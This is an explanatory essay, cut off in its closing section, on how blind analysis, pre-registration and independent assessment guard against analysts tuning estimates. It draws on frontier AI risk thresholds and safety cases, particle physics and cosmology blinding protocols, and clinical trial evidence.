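# Blind analysis and pre-specified methods as defences against motivated risk estimation

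## How can an acceptance limit distort the risk estimate compared with it?

Blind analysis and pre-specified methods are ways to keep people from steering an analysis towards the answer they want. In a blind analysis, which is common in particle physics, the analysts cannot see the result, or anything that would reveal it, until they have fixed the method. A pre-specified method is fixed before anyone knows the result. Clinical researchers pre-specify their methods by filing a dated plan with an outside registry (pre-registration), and some regulators prescribe how companies must calculate a risk.

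Risk calculations need this kind of protection because they can decide whether an activity goes ahead. A risk estimate is a stated probability of harm, or an expected amount of harm, over a given period. An acceptance limit is the level of estimated risk above which an activity may not go ahead, or may go ahead only with further safeguards. For example, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. The people who make the estimate often work for the organisation that wants to go ahead, and they know the limit, so they have a reason to arrive at a low number. Motivated estimation means choosing data, assumptions or methods because of the answer they give, and people can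 do it without realising it.

Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, is the newest field where an acceptance limit could distort risk estimates. The companies that build these models publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does if it finds them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these frameworks set limits on capability, as a stand-in for risk, and do not state a likelihood and severity of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds for cyberattacks in July 2026 and found that OpenAI's was based on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's was based on added expected harm, and Anthropic's framework had none. Frontier AI companies therefore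 rarely compare a number of expected deaths with a numerical limit today, but they may have to before long. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) has since set out how to build models whose output one could compare with such a limit.

### A worked example of tuning

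Suppose a company wants to release a model that might help people carry out lethal attacks, and the acceptance limit is 10 expected deaths per year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The company's analyst needs a risk model, which is the set of scenarios, quantities and formulas that turns evidence into a risk estimate. This one has a single scenario, that is, one described path from a hazard to a harm, and a formula with three terms:

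expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success

The first estimate is 40 attempts × a 0.005 success rate × 100 deaths per success = 20 expected deaths, twice the limit. So the analyst rechecks the inputs. Ten of the 40 attempts look more like threats than attempts, and a stricter definition leaves 30. The success rate includes some old cases from before security improved, and excluding them lowers it to 0.004. One freak event raises the average death toll, and excluding it lowers the average to 80. The estimate is now 30 × 0.004 × 80 = 9.6, which is below the limit of 10, so the release can go ahead.

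No change reduced its term by more than a quarter. A reviewer who looked at the changes one at a time would probably accept all of them, and might be right to. Each is an analytic choice, a point in an analysis where several options are defensible and the result depends on which one the analyst picks. But the analyst picked an option that lowered the estimate every time, because the first answer was unwelcome. An analyst looking just as hard for reasons to raise the estimate might have ended with 50 attempts, a success rate of 0.006 and 120 deaths, for an estimate of 36.

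With a low, middle and high option for each term, there are 27 possible estimates, and only the lowest, 9.6, is below the limit. The next lowest is 12. An analyst who picked options without regard to the answer would rarely arrive at 9.6, but one who keeps revising until the estimate falls below the limit will eventually reach it.

Small changes have this large an effect because the formula multiplies them. Cutting each of three terms by about 21 per cent halves their product, and with ten terms a cut of less than 7 per cent each is enough. The reasoning in a more detailed risk model is easier to see, but the model also contains more numbers that someone can shade by an amount too small to argue about.

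AI researchers now propose a similar formula. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm from misuse as attempts times chance of success times harm per success, summed over the different kinds of attack. For an attack with several phases, the chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each phase. They describe their inputs as their own priors, chosen for illustration. Their calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the choice of a figure within that interval can change the resulting harm estimates tenfold. Their benchmark is $1 billion of added harm a year. If a model can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, the estimated harm from releasing it to the general public exceeds that benchmark anywhere in the interval. If access is restricted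 to trusted customers, whether the estimate exceeds the benchmark depends on the calibration. Tuning is therefore most likely to change the result when an honest estimate would fall fairly near the limit. An analyst would have to tune much more boldly to bring a release under the limit if its honest estimate were ten or more times too high.

Many AI developers also choose a baseline, which the invented example leaves out. They judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using quite different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If a competitor has already released a dangerous model, using it as the baseline makes the added risk look small, even if no other input changes.

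### Three routes to a low number

In the example, the analyst chose methods by their effect on the answer. An estimate can also be too low because people stop looking for errors once they like the result, or because they run several analyses and report only the one they like. Distinguishing these causes is useful because a measure that prevents one may not prevent another. The best evidence for all three comes from academic research, where the welcome answer is usually a positive finding rather than a low risk. Nuzzo (2015) collected much of this evidence in *Fooling Ourselves*, a feature for *Nature*.

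Choosing data by their effect on the result is common, at least among psychologists. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in the United States, 43 per cent admitted that they had decided to throw out data only after checking how this changed the result, and 58 per cent had looked at the results before deciding whether to collect more data. They mostly defended these practices, which suggests that they did not consider them cheating.

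Such choices can change the result even when nobody is cheating. In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked them whether football referees are more likely to show a red card to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but individual estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very strong bias. The teams then reviewed one another's methods and still did not agree on which was best. None of them had an acceptance limit to meet. A company that wanted a particular answer to a question this open could get it without inventing anything, by choosing one competent team's method over another's.

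Stopping the search for errors is harder to spot, because every correction the analyst makes may be a real one. The statistician Andrew Gelman had to retract the central section of a paper after a student noticed that one variable had the wrong sign. Gelman had missed it for years because the results looked reasonable. Nuzzo also describes a study of 165 experiments at three leading molecular biology laboratories. When a result did not fit expectations, the scientists blamed how they had run the experiment in 88 per cent of cases. When it did fit, they barely checked. The errors that survive are then those that produce expected results. In an analysis of more than 250 psychology papers, over 90 per cent of the mistakes large enough to change whether a result counted as significant favoured what the researchers expected. In the invented example, a spreadsheet slip that produced 8 on the first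 pass would very likely go uncorrected.

Half of the psychologists in the 2012 survey had reported selectively, including only the studies that "worked". A journalist and a filmmaker showed how misleading this can be by setting out to prove that chocolate makes people lose weight. They took 18 measurements on 15 people, some of whom had eaten extra chocolate, and published the three results that looked significant, which would often happen by chance. The equivalent in risk assessment is a file that includes the estimate of 9.6 but omits the estimate of 20.

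These percentages come from what people admitted in one discipline, under a different incentive, so they do not transfer to engineers or AI companies. The same mechanisms probably operate there, though, since they require only a preferred answer and some freedom in how to reach it. One sign would be reported estimates that bunch just under a limit, and researchers can look for this in other regulated fields.

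### What a limit prevents and what it encourages

Acceptance limits are still useful, because a company without one can produce its estimate first and then explain why that much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count preventing this among the main arguments for limits, since a company that has said in advance it will accept at most 10 expected deaths cannot easily decide afterwards that 20 is fine. But they also point out that once the limit is fixed, only the estimate can change, so the incentive to make it low gets stronger.

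Risk estimates for frontier AI are easy to distort. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates have to rest on modelling and expert judgement. Companies also know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to attack what. A company can use this uncertainty to get the result it wants, and the calculation will lend that result what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility". They expect the incentive to be weaker, though still present, where a company uses the risk limit only to set its capability thresholds, because the estimate then affects release less directly.

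The trade still seems worth making, because outsiders can at least try to check a distorted estimate against evidence, whereas they can't check a claim, made after the event, that the risk was acceptable all along. This only helps if somebody does the checking, and the remedies that Koessler and colleagues propose mostly address that. Regulators could verify a company's estimates, which may mean making their own. They could also require companies to use more assessors, from different backgrounds and from outside, or to break a risk into separate events and give each event to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much a model helps with the idea, and others would estimate how much it helps with acquiring, magnifying, formulating and releasing the agent.

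Splitting the work among assessors is the cleverest of these proposals, since no assessor can tell how much to lower their part to bring the total under the limit. But they would all still know that a lower number is more welcome. If five assessors each lower their part by 13 per cent, the product falls by about half, even if they never talk. Whoever combines the parts also still decides which scenarios to include, where to divide them and whether to ask an assessor to reconsider.

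Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until risk estimates become more reliable, limits should inform decisions but not determine them. Decisions would then depend less on the estimate, so there would be less reason to tune it. But they would also let a company keep a capability threshold that is too lax according to its own risk estimate, if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This allows some of the after-the-fact arguing that the limit was meant to prevent.

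### Safety cases as motivated reasoning

Some companies and researchers hope to use safety cases to justify releasing AI systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power. The conclusion of a safety case includes an acceptance limit, because "acceptably safe" means that the risk is below some limit, and the people writing it know that conclusion before they start.

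Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, conclude that constructing a safety case "is an example of motivated reasoning". They rely on a distinction from psychology between reasoning that aims at an accurate judgement and reasoning that aims at a particular judgement. Developers who write safety cases for their own systems risk doing the latter. For instance, they might test a model's hacking ability on substitute tasks that are less likely to reveal it, such as tasks that are too hard, and then cite the model's failure as evidence that it is harmless.

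Confidence in the components of a safety case multiplies in the same way as the terms of a risk model. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. They calculated that 95 per cent confidence in the whole requires 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. At 97 per cent each, the total drops to about 81 per cent. Overstating confidence in each component by a little over two percentage points is therefore enough to raise the total from 81 to 95 per cent, and few experts could say whether their confidence in a claim about future attackers is 97 per cent or 99.

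Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, told a nuclear industry audience that its safety case had described the aircraft as safe "when manifestly it was not". The document missed obvious risks, and the faults of the military's safety case system included "prior assumptions of safety". The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would at least have directed their writers' attention to the dangers. When AI researchers proposed reviewing a risk case alongside each safety case, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) objected in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence had already reviewed the method and rejected it.

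Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases need not be exercises in confirmation. In their account, a good one starts with the design and collects evidence about hazards until the system goes out of service, so that it shapes the system as well as defending it. They object that current AI developers write the case after building the model and rest it on having found nothing wrong. This is a fair answer to the charge against safety cases in general, but it does not help much when a company writes the case late, with a release depending on it.

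Barrett and colleagues propose countering the developers' bias with an opposing one instead of trying to remove it. Developers argue for safety as well as they can, like a defence lawyer, and challengers try to break the argument, like a prosecutor. The challengers come first from the team, then from elsewhere in the company, then from outside. As evidence, Barrett and colleagues cite a single anecdote, in which an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch that the safety case had missed. One of the reviewers attributed this partly to having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The courtroom comparison also depends on there being a judge and roughly equal access to the evidence, and an outside challenger of an AI company may have neither.

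### Hiding the result, fixing the method, changing who estimates

The possible defences against motivated estimation are to hide the result from the analysts, fix the method before they know the result, or change who makes the estimate. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist who want more fields to adopt blind analysis, say that how well such measures work is a question for research. The answer might differ from case to case.

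Hiding the result from analysts removes the information they would need to tune it. An analyst who doesn't know whether the product is 20 or 9.6 can't tell which definition of an attempt to prefer, or when it would be convenient to stop looking for errors. After unblinding, a company could still withhold an unwelcome estimate unless it has promised to publish the result regardless.

Analysts who fix the method in advance must define an attempt, choose a source for the success rate and decide how to treat freak events before anyone knows the total. If the plan is public, outsiders can also compare it with the final report and see what was left out. A plan does less to prevent errors, since it can't list mistakes that nobody has found yet. It is also a weaker safeguard for risk models in particular, because anyone can see in advance that counting 30 attempts will give a lower estimate than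 counting 40. A company that writes its own method can therefore tune the estimate through the choices in its plan.

Having someone else make the estimate addresses the motive, but that person is still free to choose how to make it. The 29 teams that analysed the football data had nothing to gain from any particular answer, yet their results varied widely. Such variation does less harm than a consistent bias towards low estimates, provided the company can't choose its assessor after seeing what each would estimate.

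## How does blind analysis work in particle physics, and does it reduce bias?

Around 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He warned at the end of his paper that it is easier than people generally realise to "unconsciously work toward a certain value". An experimenter can do this without altering any data, by looking for corrections that move the result toward that value and losing interest in the others.

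Dunnington did his whole analysis without being able to calculate the result. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, which had to be about 340 degrees. He asked his machinist to pick an angle close to that and build the apparatus with it, and he measured the angle only when he was ready to publish. The physicists Klein and Roodman, who tell this story in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, date the modern form of the practice to about 1990. It has since spread to many experiments.

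### How tuned cuts create a false signal

Much of particle physics consists of counting events, such as particle collisions or decays, that a detector records. Analysts want to pick out the few events that show the process they are looking for (the signal) from the many that only resemble it (the background). They do this with cuts, which are requirements an event must meet to stay in the sample, such as a minimum energy. A cut seldom has one best setting. The experiment may be about equally sensitive over a wide range of settings, even though the result changes as individual events drop in or out. Analysts who can see the result may choose the setting that gives the number they like.

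Klein and Roodman give a formula for the size of the false signal this can produce:

significance = (product of all A′/A − 1) × √(N × product of all A)

N is the number of events in the region where the signal would appear. A is the share of events that a cut keeps in the long run, and A′ is the larger share it keeps in this data set because the analysts tuned the cut. The significance is the size of the excess compared with the usual random variation, which physicists call sigma.

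In their example, N is 2,500 and there are ten cuts, each of which should keep 90 per cent of events. With no real signal, about 872 events should remain, give or take about 30 from random variation. If each cut keeps 1 per cent more events than it should, on average, the surplus compounds to 10.5 per cent and about 963 events remain. The excess of 91 is roughly 3 sigma, and chance alone would produce one that large only about once in a thousand experiments. Small changes compounded in the same way in the previous section's invented risk model, where three modest changes halved the estimate.

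Klein and Roodman admit that a bias of 1 per cent per cut is harder to achieve than it sounds. The number of events surviving the first cut varies randomly by only about 0.7 per cent, so an analyst would have to tune the cut heavily or start with a lucky fluctuation. Later cuts are easier to bias because fewer events remain and their number varies by a larger percentage.

Physicists have produced false signals in this way. Harrison's *Blind Analysis* describes a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that reported in the 1960s that the peak of a particle called the A2 was split in two. Theorists discussed the split for several years, but other experiments could not find it. In 1971 the group's spokesman revealed that they had discarded whole runs of data in which the split did not appear, apparently because they thought something must have been wrong with the running conditions.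 In 1984 the Crystal Ball collaboration announced a new particle, the zeta, based on a peak that emerged after half a dozen cuts and some additional "tuning" cuts. When the physicists removed one of the cuts, the peak disappeared. The collaboration later analysed a second batch of data blind and found that the zeta was not real.

### Ways to hide the answer

The simplest technique is the hidden signal box, which suits searches for very rare processes. Experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory used it to look for a decay of the neutral kaon, an unstable particle, into a muon and an electron. Accepted theory did not predict this decay, and the experiment could have detected it if it occurred in one of every hundred billion kaon decays. In such a search, simulations show where real decays would appear on a plot of two quantities, which for E791 were the combined mass of the muon and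 electron and their sideways momentum. The analysts draw a box around that region and remove every event inside it from their working data. They use the events outside the box to tune the cuts and to predict how much background to expect inside it. They open the box only after the cuts and the background prediction are fixed. E791's box was empty, so the team published an upper limit on how often the decay can occur.

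The box should start slightly larger than the region of interest. Analysts can shrink it later without seeing its contents, but enlarging it would bring in events they had already looked at. They also need to know where the signal would be and have some way of estimating the background in the box from events outside it. A problem arises if the opened box contains obvious background that a forgotten cut would have removed. Klein and Roodman would allow the team to apply the cut late if it works out how this affects the statistics and tells readers. The team could also keep the events and accept a weaker limit. Ideally, it decides which to do before opening the box.

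Analysts who want to measure a quantity precisely have to study the signal itself, so they can't put it in a box. They can still hide the number that comes out at the end. The KTeV experiment measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decays of kaons, a quantity that physicists write as ε′/ε. Its fitting program never displayed the true value during the analysis. It displayed

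hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

where a random-number generator had chosen both the sign and the constant C, and the physicists knew neither. Theorists had predicted values from a few ten-thousandths up to about fifteen, and two earlier experiments disagreed with each other. KTeV drew C from a bell curve with a width of about sixty ten-thousandths, easily enough to cover all of these.

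As an invented example, suppose the unblinded result is 20 ten-thousandths, the sign is minus and C is −35. The screen shows −55. The analysts then make a correction that raises the unblinded result to 22, and the screen shows −57. They can see how much the correction changed the result, which they need to know, but not whether it brought them closer to the theorists' prediction or to either of the earlier experiments.

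The random sign works because nobody can tell which way a new cut will move ε′/ε without running the fit, whereas the direction was obvious in the invented risk formula.

Harrison recounts that KTeV ran two analyses in parallel, each with its own random sign and constant so that neither could influence the other. When both were complete, the teams switched to the same sign and constant and compared their results without knowing the true value. They revealed that value one week before the public announcement and changed nothing in the analysis during that week.

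Other experiments have hidden a quantity needed to calculate the answer, as Dunnington did. In 1985 a group at the University of California at Irvine tested Newton's law of gravity to about one part in ten thousand while knowing one test mass only to within 1 per cent. Someone outside the group kept the exact figure. The physicists who measured the magnetism of the muon at Brookhaven split the work between two teams, each responsible for one of the two frequencies needed to calculate the answer. Each team also added a secret offset to its frequency so that the two could talk without revealing the answer. This goes further than the proposal to divide an AI risk among several assessors, because each assessor would still see their own true numbers.

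Sometimes plots reveal the answer even when the number is hidden. The BaBar experiment measured an asymmetry between the decays of B mesons and those of their antiparticles. Anyone who plotted the decay times of the two kinds separately could see the asymmetry's rough size and direction. Roodman (2003) explains in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* how the collaboration disguised it. The analysts hid the fitted value as KTeV had done. In their plots, they also reversed the time axis for one kind of decay, which made the two curves look nearly alike, and shifted everything by an unknown amount to hide where zero was. The smooth shape of the fitted curve would also have revealed the answer, so they plotted only the differences between the curve and the data. After a couple of rounds, they realized that they didn't need separate plots, because plotting both kinds of decay together also hides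 the asymmetry.

Analysts can also develop the method on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, used 10 per cent of its data for this in one search and then discarded that part. The MiniBooNE neutrino experiment opened only 0.5 per cent. The sample has to be random and cover all the conditions under which the detector ran. There is no right size, because a small sample may miss a rare background and a large one lets analysts tune the method to the data they will report. Klein and Roodman suggest leaving the sample out of the final result if it exceeds about 30 per cent. By itself the technique protects only against tuning to chance fluctuations, because a method that analysts prefer for being biased in a direction they like will be just as biased on the remaining data.

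Analysts can also hide the true count by mixing an unknown number of simulated signal events into the data and removing them at the end. Simulations are often not realistic enough for this, so the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada used real events. It was counting neutrons that neutrinos from the Sun had knocked loose, and it included an unknown number of nearly identical neutrons from cosmic rays. With only this addition, analysts would have known that the true count could not exceed the one they saw, so the collaboration also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20 and 40 per cent. The result, 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, agreed well with the 5.09 million it had published from an earlier phase, and the blinding makes that agreement more convincing.

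None of these techniques works when people pick out the signal or reject the background by looking at individual events, because they can't judge an event they can't see. Searches for new particles of unknown mass are also hard to blind, since there is no obvious place to put a box, yet Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. In these cases, Klein and Roodman recommend developing the method on part of the data, and they hope someone will invent a better technique.

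Large collaborations also control who may reveal the result. At BaBar, analysts presented their cuts, expected background and estimated errors to a working group and asked for permission to unblind. The reviewers therefore criticised the method before anyone knew the result, so their criticism could not depend on whether they liked the result.

### A full protocol: the Dark Energy Survey

Cosmologists have adopted the physicists' method and have one of its most detailed current protocols. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, analysed six years of images covering about an eighth of the sky. They measured S8, a number that describes how strongly matter clumps together, using the positions of 9 million galaxies and the slight distortions that gravity causes in the shapes of 140 million more distant ones. Similar earlier surveys tended to find a slightly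 lower S8 than cosmologists infer from the oldest light in the universe. A large enough gap would mean that the standard model of cosmology is wrong, so everyone on the team knew which results would be exciting and which would be reassuring.

The team blinded the analysis at three levels and removed the blinding one level at a time. At the first level, it multiplied all the galaxy distortions by an unknown factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The team used this altered catalogue until it had passed a set of tests for errors, such as checking that the distortions did not follow the blurring caused by the telescope.

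At the second level, the team altered the statistics it had calculated from the catalogue to roughly what they would have been in a universe with different properties. The analysts did not know what those properties were. The altered statistics remained consistent with one another, so the analysts could still search for inconsistencies that would indicate a fault. They had to finish choosing their measurements and models before they saw the real statistics.

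At the third level, they fitted the cosmological model to the real data without looking at the resulting values. They tested how well the model fitted and whether different parts of the data agreed. For each test they calculated, roughly, what share of the data sets predicted by the model would look even less likely than the real one, and they set the pass mark at 0.01. They also checked whether the fit pushed any calibration settings to implausible values. If everything passed, they would recalculate the uncertainties, rerun the fits, repeat the tests and only then look at S8.

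It did not pass. The nearer galaxies were divided by distance into six slices, and a calibration setting for the second slice was right up against its limit. Four of the tests gave values below 0.01.

| Test | All data | Without the second slice |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to all the data | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| Same, with a more flexible model of dark energy | 0.007 | 0.060 |
| Distortions around nearer galaxies, compared with the other data | 0.000 | 0.053 |
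| Distortions of distant galaxies, compared with the other data | 0.004 | 0.049 |

The team went back through most of the analysis and ran the blind fits three times, but could not find the cause. They tried tripling the uncertainty on the suspicious calibration settings, which raised the main test result to 0.01, right at the pass mark. Abbott and colleagues instead left out the second slice, after which the main analysis passed its tests, and they unblinded. S8 came out at 0.789 ± 0.012, which is 2.6 sigma below the value from the cosmic microwave background. They do not regard this as substantial evidence of a conflict. When they then put the second slice back in, S8 hardly changed.

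Abbott and colleagues credit a detailed plan, written in advance, with preventing improvised decisions. But the plan could hardly have specified that the second slice would be dropped, so the team still had to make that judgement after seeing tests fail. The judgement is trustworthy because nobody knew which way it would move S8. An advantage of blinding over a plan alone is that analysts who meet a surprise can change the method without being able to favour the answer they want.

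The team made two exceptions to the pass mark. It exempted one test because simulations showed that the test could fail even when nothing was wrong. In a second version of the analysis, with a more complicated model of how galaxies trace matter, one test remained at 0.004 even without the second slice, and the team reported that version anyway. The team could not have used either exception to steer S8, but both show that a numerical threshold leaves some room for discretion.

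### Evidence that the bias existed

Measurements of the speed of light are the classic suspected case of bias. Four measurements between 1930 and 1940 agreed with one another but were all about 17 kilometres per second away from the value that physicists later established. One scientist who reviewed the errors in these experiments suspected that investigators look for mistakes until their result is close to the accepted value, and then stop. Klein and Roodman think stopping too early is probably the most common bias in their field.

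They also ran a rough test on past measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They checked whether each measurement was closer to the average published before it or to the much more precise value known in 2004. For this they used chi-squared, which divides each measurement's distance from a reference value by the experimenters' stated uncertainty, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the measurements scatter around the reference value and the stated uncertainties are right, the total should be about 83. It was 131.2 for the earlier averages and 249.7 for the 2004 values, so the measurements were considerably closer to the averages physicists already accepted.

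Klein and Roodman do not claim that this proves bias. They chose the four quantities themselves, and joke that their selection is "hence biased". Experiments that use the same technique can share an unnoticed error and so agree on a wrong value. Physicists may also have been unaware for years of a correction that would have shifted all the values. Either would produce the same pattern even if the experimenters were impartial.

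Results can also agree too well. Independent measurements should scatter by about as much as their stated uncertainties. Roodman looked at 14 measurements comparing the lifetimes of two kinds of B meson and found so little scatter that chance would produce it only 1.5 per cent of the time. Harrison found even less scatter among measurements of one quantity by several experiments at CERN's LEP collider. The experimenters may have overestimated their errors, but the scatter was still rather small when he ignored part of those errors. He concedes that he may have picked a striking example from many unremarkable ones.

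This evidence makes bias likely, but it does not show how large the bias was or that blinding removes it. The Crystal Ball's zeta disappeared in a blind analysis, which suggests that blinding helped, but that analysis also used new data, and a chance fluctuation would have disappeared too. Anbajagane, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* that the comparable galaxy surveys made few or no changes to their analyses after unblinding. They conclude that this makes the agreement between the surveys more meaningful. That inference is fair, but it does not tell us what results the surveys would have produced without blinding.

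Medicine has come closer to a controlled test of whether blinding reduces bias. In some clinical trials, two people judge the same outcome, but only one knows which patients received the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, pooled 21 such trials, most with outcomes requiring some subjective judgement. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 per cent on average (95 per cent interval, 4 to 57 per cent). They classified only a few patients differently, so a check of individual judgements would have found the two assessors mostly in agreement.

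Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller effect in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They compared blinded and unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses, which covered 1,153 trials. On average, there was no clear difference in estimated treatment effects, whether the trials blinded patients, medical staff or outcome assessors. They thought blinding might matter less than people believe, but also that their estimates might be too imprecise or the two groups of trials might have differed in other ways. They still recommended blinding as a safeguard.

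The earlier study is the cleaner comparison because it holds the trial constant and changes only what the assessor knows. But trials that employ two assessors are probably those where people already suspect bias, so 36 per cent is unlikely to be typical. Taken together, the two studies most plausibly suggest that knowledge can distort assessments a lot when they leave room for judgement, but has little effect otherwise. In physics, choosing cuts and deciding when to stop looking for errors leave plenty of room for judgement. The comparison is still loose, since an outcome assessor judges one patient at a time and, blinded or not, does not see the final result.

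### What blinding does not prevent

Blinding addresses only the bias that comes from analysts' hopes and expectations. A badly calibrated detector produces the same wrong result whether or not the analysis is blind, and Klein and Roodman stress that a blind analysis is not necessarily correct.

Blind analysis also assumes that the analysts are basically honest. Bernauer, Cline and colleagues (2023) are unusually explicit about this in *Blinding for precision scattering experiments*. They work on MUSE, an experiment that will measure the size of the proton, about which earlier experiments disagree. Their threat model (a computer security term for the list of dangers a system must withstand) includes bias among the analysts and the accidental release of results, but not a determined insider with a lot of computing power. All members of the collaboration need access to the analysis software,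 and anyone with access can remove the part that does the blinding.

MUSE tries to make cheating inconvenient. Its software hides a random share of the events, and the share varies with the scattering angle because analysts could work out a constant share from the data and correct for it. The software also encrypts the hidden events, and two of the three keyholders must agree before anyone can unblind the data. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that a competent person could probably break the encryption, but they accept this because colleagues who want to deceive each other could do so in many other ways. That seems reasonable in a scientific collaboration, but it would be less so if the analysts' employer stood to gain from a particular answer.

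Another complaint is that blinding slows the work. Klein and Roodman reply that in the experiments they describe, it caused delays only to the extent that analysts checked their work more carefully before unblinding. That may be a little optimistic, since they also say that some cross-checks have to wait until the result is visible. Blinding can also make it harder to investigate problems in the data. Anbajagane and colleagues hid their summary statistics but left their catalogue of galaxy shapes unblinded, because they had assembled the data from many different observing programmes and wanted to be free to investigate the oddities they expected.

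Worse, a blind analysis could miss a discovery. Klein and Roodman relate an anecdote from the physicist Burton Richter, whose group was looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had found that the decay happened less than once in a million times, so the group concentrated on reducing the background. Then they heard that CERN had seen it at around one in ten thousand. Richter changed a setting and immediately found the signal, which "could have been seen on the first day". Klein and Roodman answer that openly exploring part of the data would have revealed such a large signal, and that experimenters should consider this when choosing a blinding technique.

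The hardest problem is an error found after unblinding, because by then the analysts know what they would like to find. *First Cosmology Results Using Type Ia Supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey* (Brout, Scolnic and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case. The team used exploding stars to measure w, a number that describes how dark energy behaves, and unblinded in January 2018 to present preliminary results at a conference. They later realised that their description of the camera's filters had left out the atmosphere's absorption of light. They blinded the analysis again and corrected the mistake, and also retuned some simulations, improved their library of host galaxies and added several sources of uncertainty. When they unblinded again, w had risen by 0.024, and the total uncertainty had grown from 0.057 to 0.059.

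The shift was less than half the uncertainty, so it did not change the conclusions much. Still, the team could not forget what it had seen once the blinding was restored. The missing absorption was a plain error that anyone would have had to fix. The retuning and the additional uncertainties involved more choice, and the team made those decisions knowing roughly where w had been. The reader's main protection is that Brout and colleagues listed the changes and reported their combined effect.

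If a problem appears after unblinding, Bernauer and colleagues suggest freezing everything in the analysis except the correction. They also intend to unblind in stages, starting with undisputed pion data, to find faults in the method before they reach the proton measurement. The Irvine gravity group published the result it had obtained blind and later an improved one, so readers could see both.

### Is it worth the trouble?

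Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, thinks blind analysis does not reduce bias. He takes most of his evidence from Klein and Roodman's review but argues that it supports the opposite conclusion to theirs. In their histories of past measurements, the large jumps in value coincide with large improvements in precision. Golub takes this as a sign that physicists had switched to a new technique, not as a sign of bias. Blinding might therefore address a problem that physics does not have. It also makes sources of error harder to find, because experimenters often discover them only while working with the data.

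His best example is KTeV, where the team had to remove the random sign earlier than planned because it could not fully evaluate its errors without knowing which way the result was moving. He also objects to the Irvine group's decision to publish its blind result before the improvements, which he thinks meant publishing an analysis known to be wrong just because it was blind.

Golub is right that the historical evidence is weak, and Klein and Roodman say much the same. A change of technique explains why a value jumped but not why the earlier measurements had agreed so closely, although a shared error would explain that. He identifies a real drawback of blinding in KTeV, but the team could stop hiding the sign and keep the constant hidden, so it still did not know the answer. His description of the Irvine result seems unfair, because a measurement that somebody later improves was not necessarily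 wrong, and readers learn from seeing how much the improvements changed it.

Golub wants evidence of bias before physicists accept the drawbacks of preventing it. Klein and Roodman point out that nobody can estimate the size of this bias, so physicists can't include it in the stated uncertainty as they do with a faulty instrument, and should prevent it instead. Their position is stronger wherever blinding is easy, as it usually is with a hidden constant or a signal box. BaBar's members had reservations at first and then made blinding their standard practice. Golub's objection is much stronger where analysts need to see the answer to find their mistakes.

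Golub would rather rely on the experimenter's character. Good character may deter fraud, but Dunnington warned about people who do not notice what they are doing, and good character does not help them notice. Golub's stronger objection comes from medicine, where he says double-blind trials did not stop bias when drug companies were determined to get a particular result. A company could run a properly blinded trial and leave an unwelcome result unpublished, or repeat the trial until it got a better one. Medical journals responded by requiring researchers to register trials before starting them.

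## What does pre-registration fix in clinical trials, and has it worked?

Clinical trial researchers set out their plans in three documents. The registry entry is a short, dated public summary. The protocol describes the trial in full, and an ethics committee approves it before any patient joins. The statistical analysis plan details the calculations, and statisticians may finish it much later, as long as they do so before learning which patients received which treatment. Strictly speaking, pre-registration is only the registry entry, and its success depends a good deal on how much of the protocol and analysis plan outsiders can see.

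### What the plan fixes, and when

The most important item in the registry entry is the primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked. In a trial of a heart drug, it might be death from any cause within 30 days. Everything else the researchers compare is a secondary outcome. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), the World Health Organization's minimum entry also covers the condition, the treatment, who may take part, the number of patients and the key secondary outcomes, but not the statistical methods.

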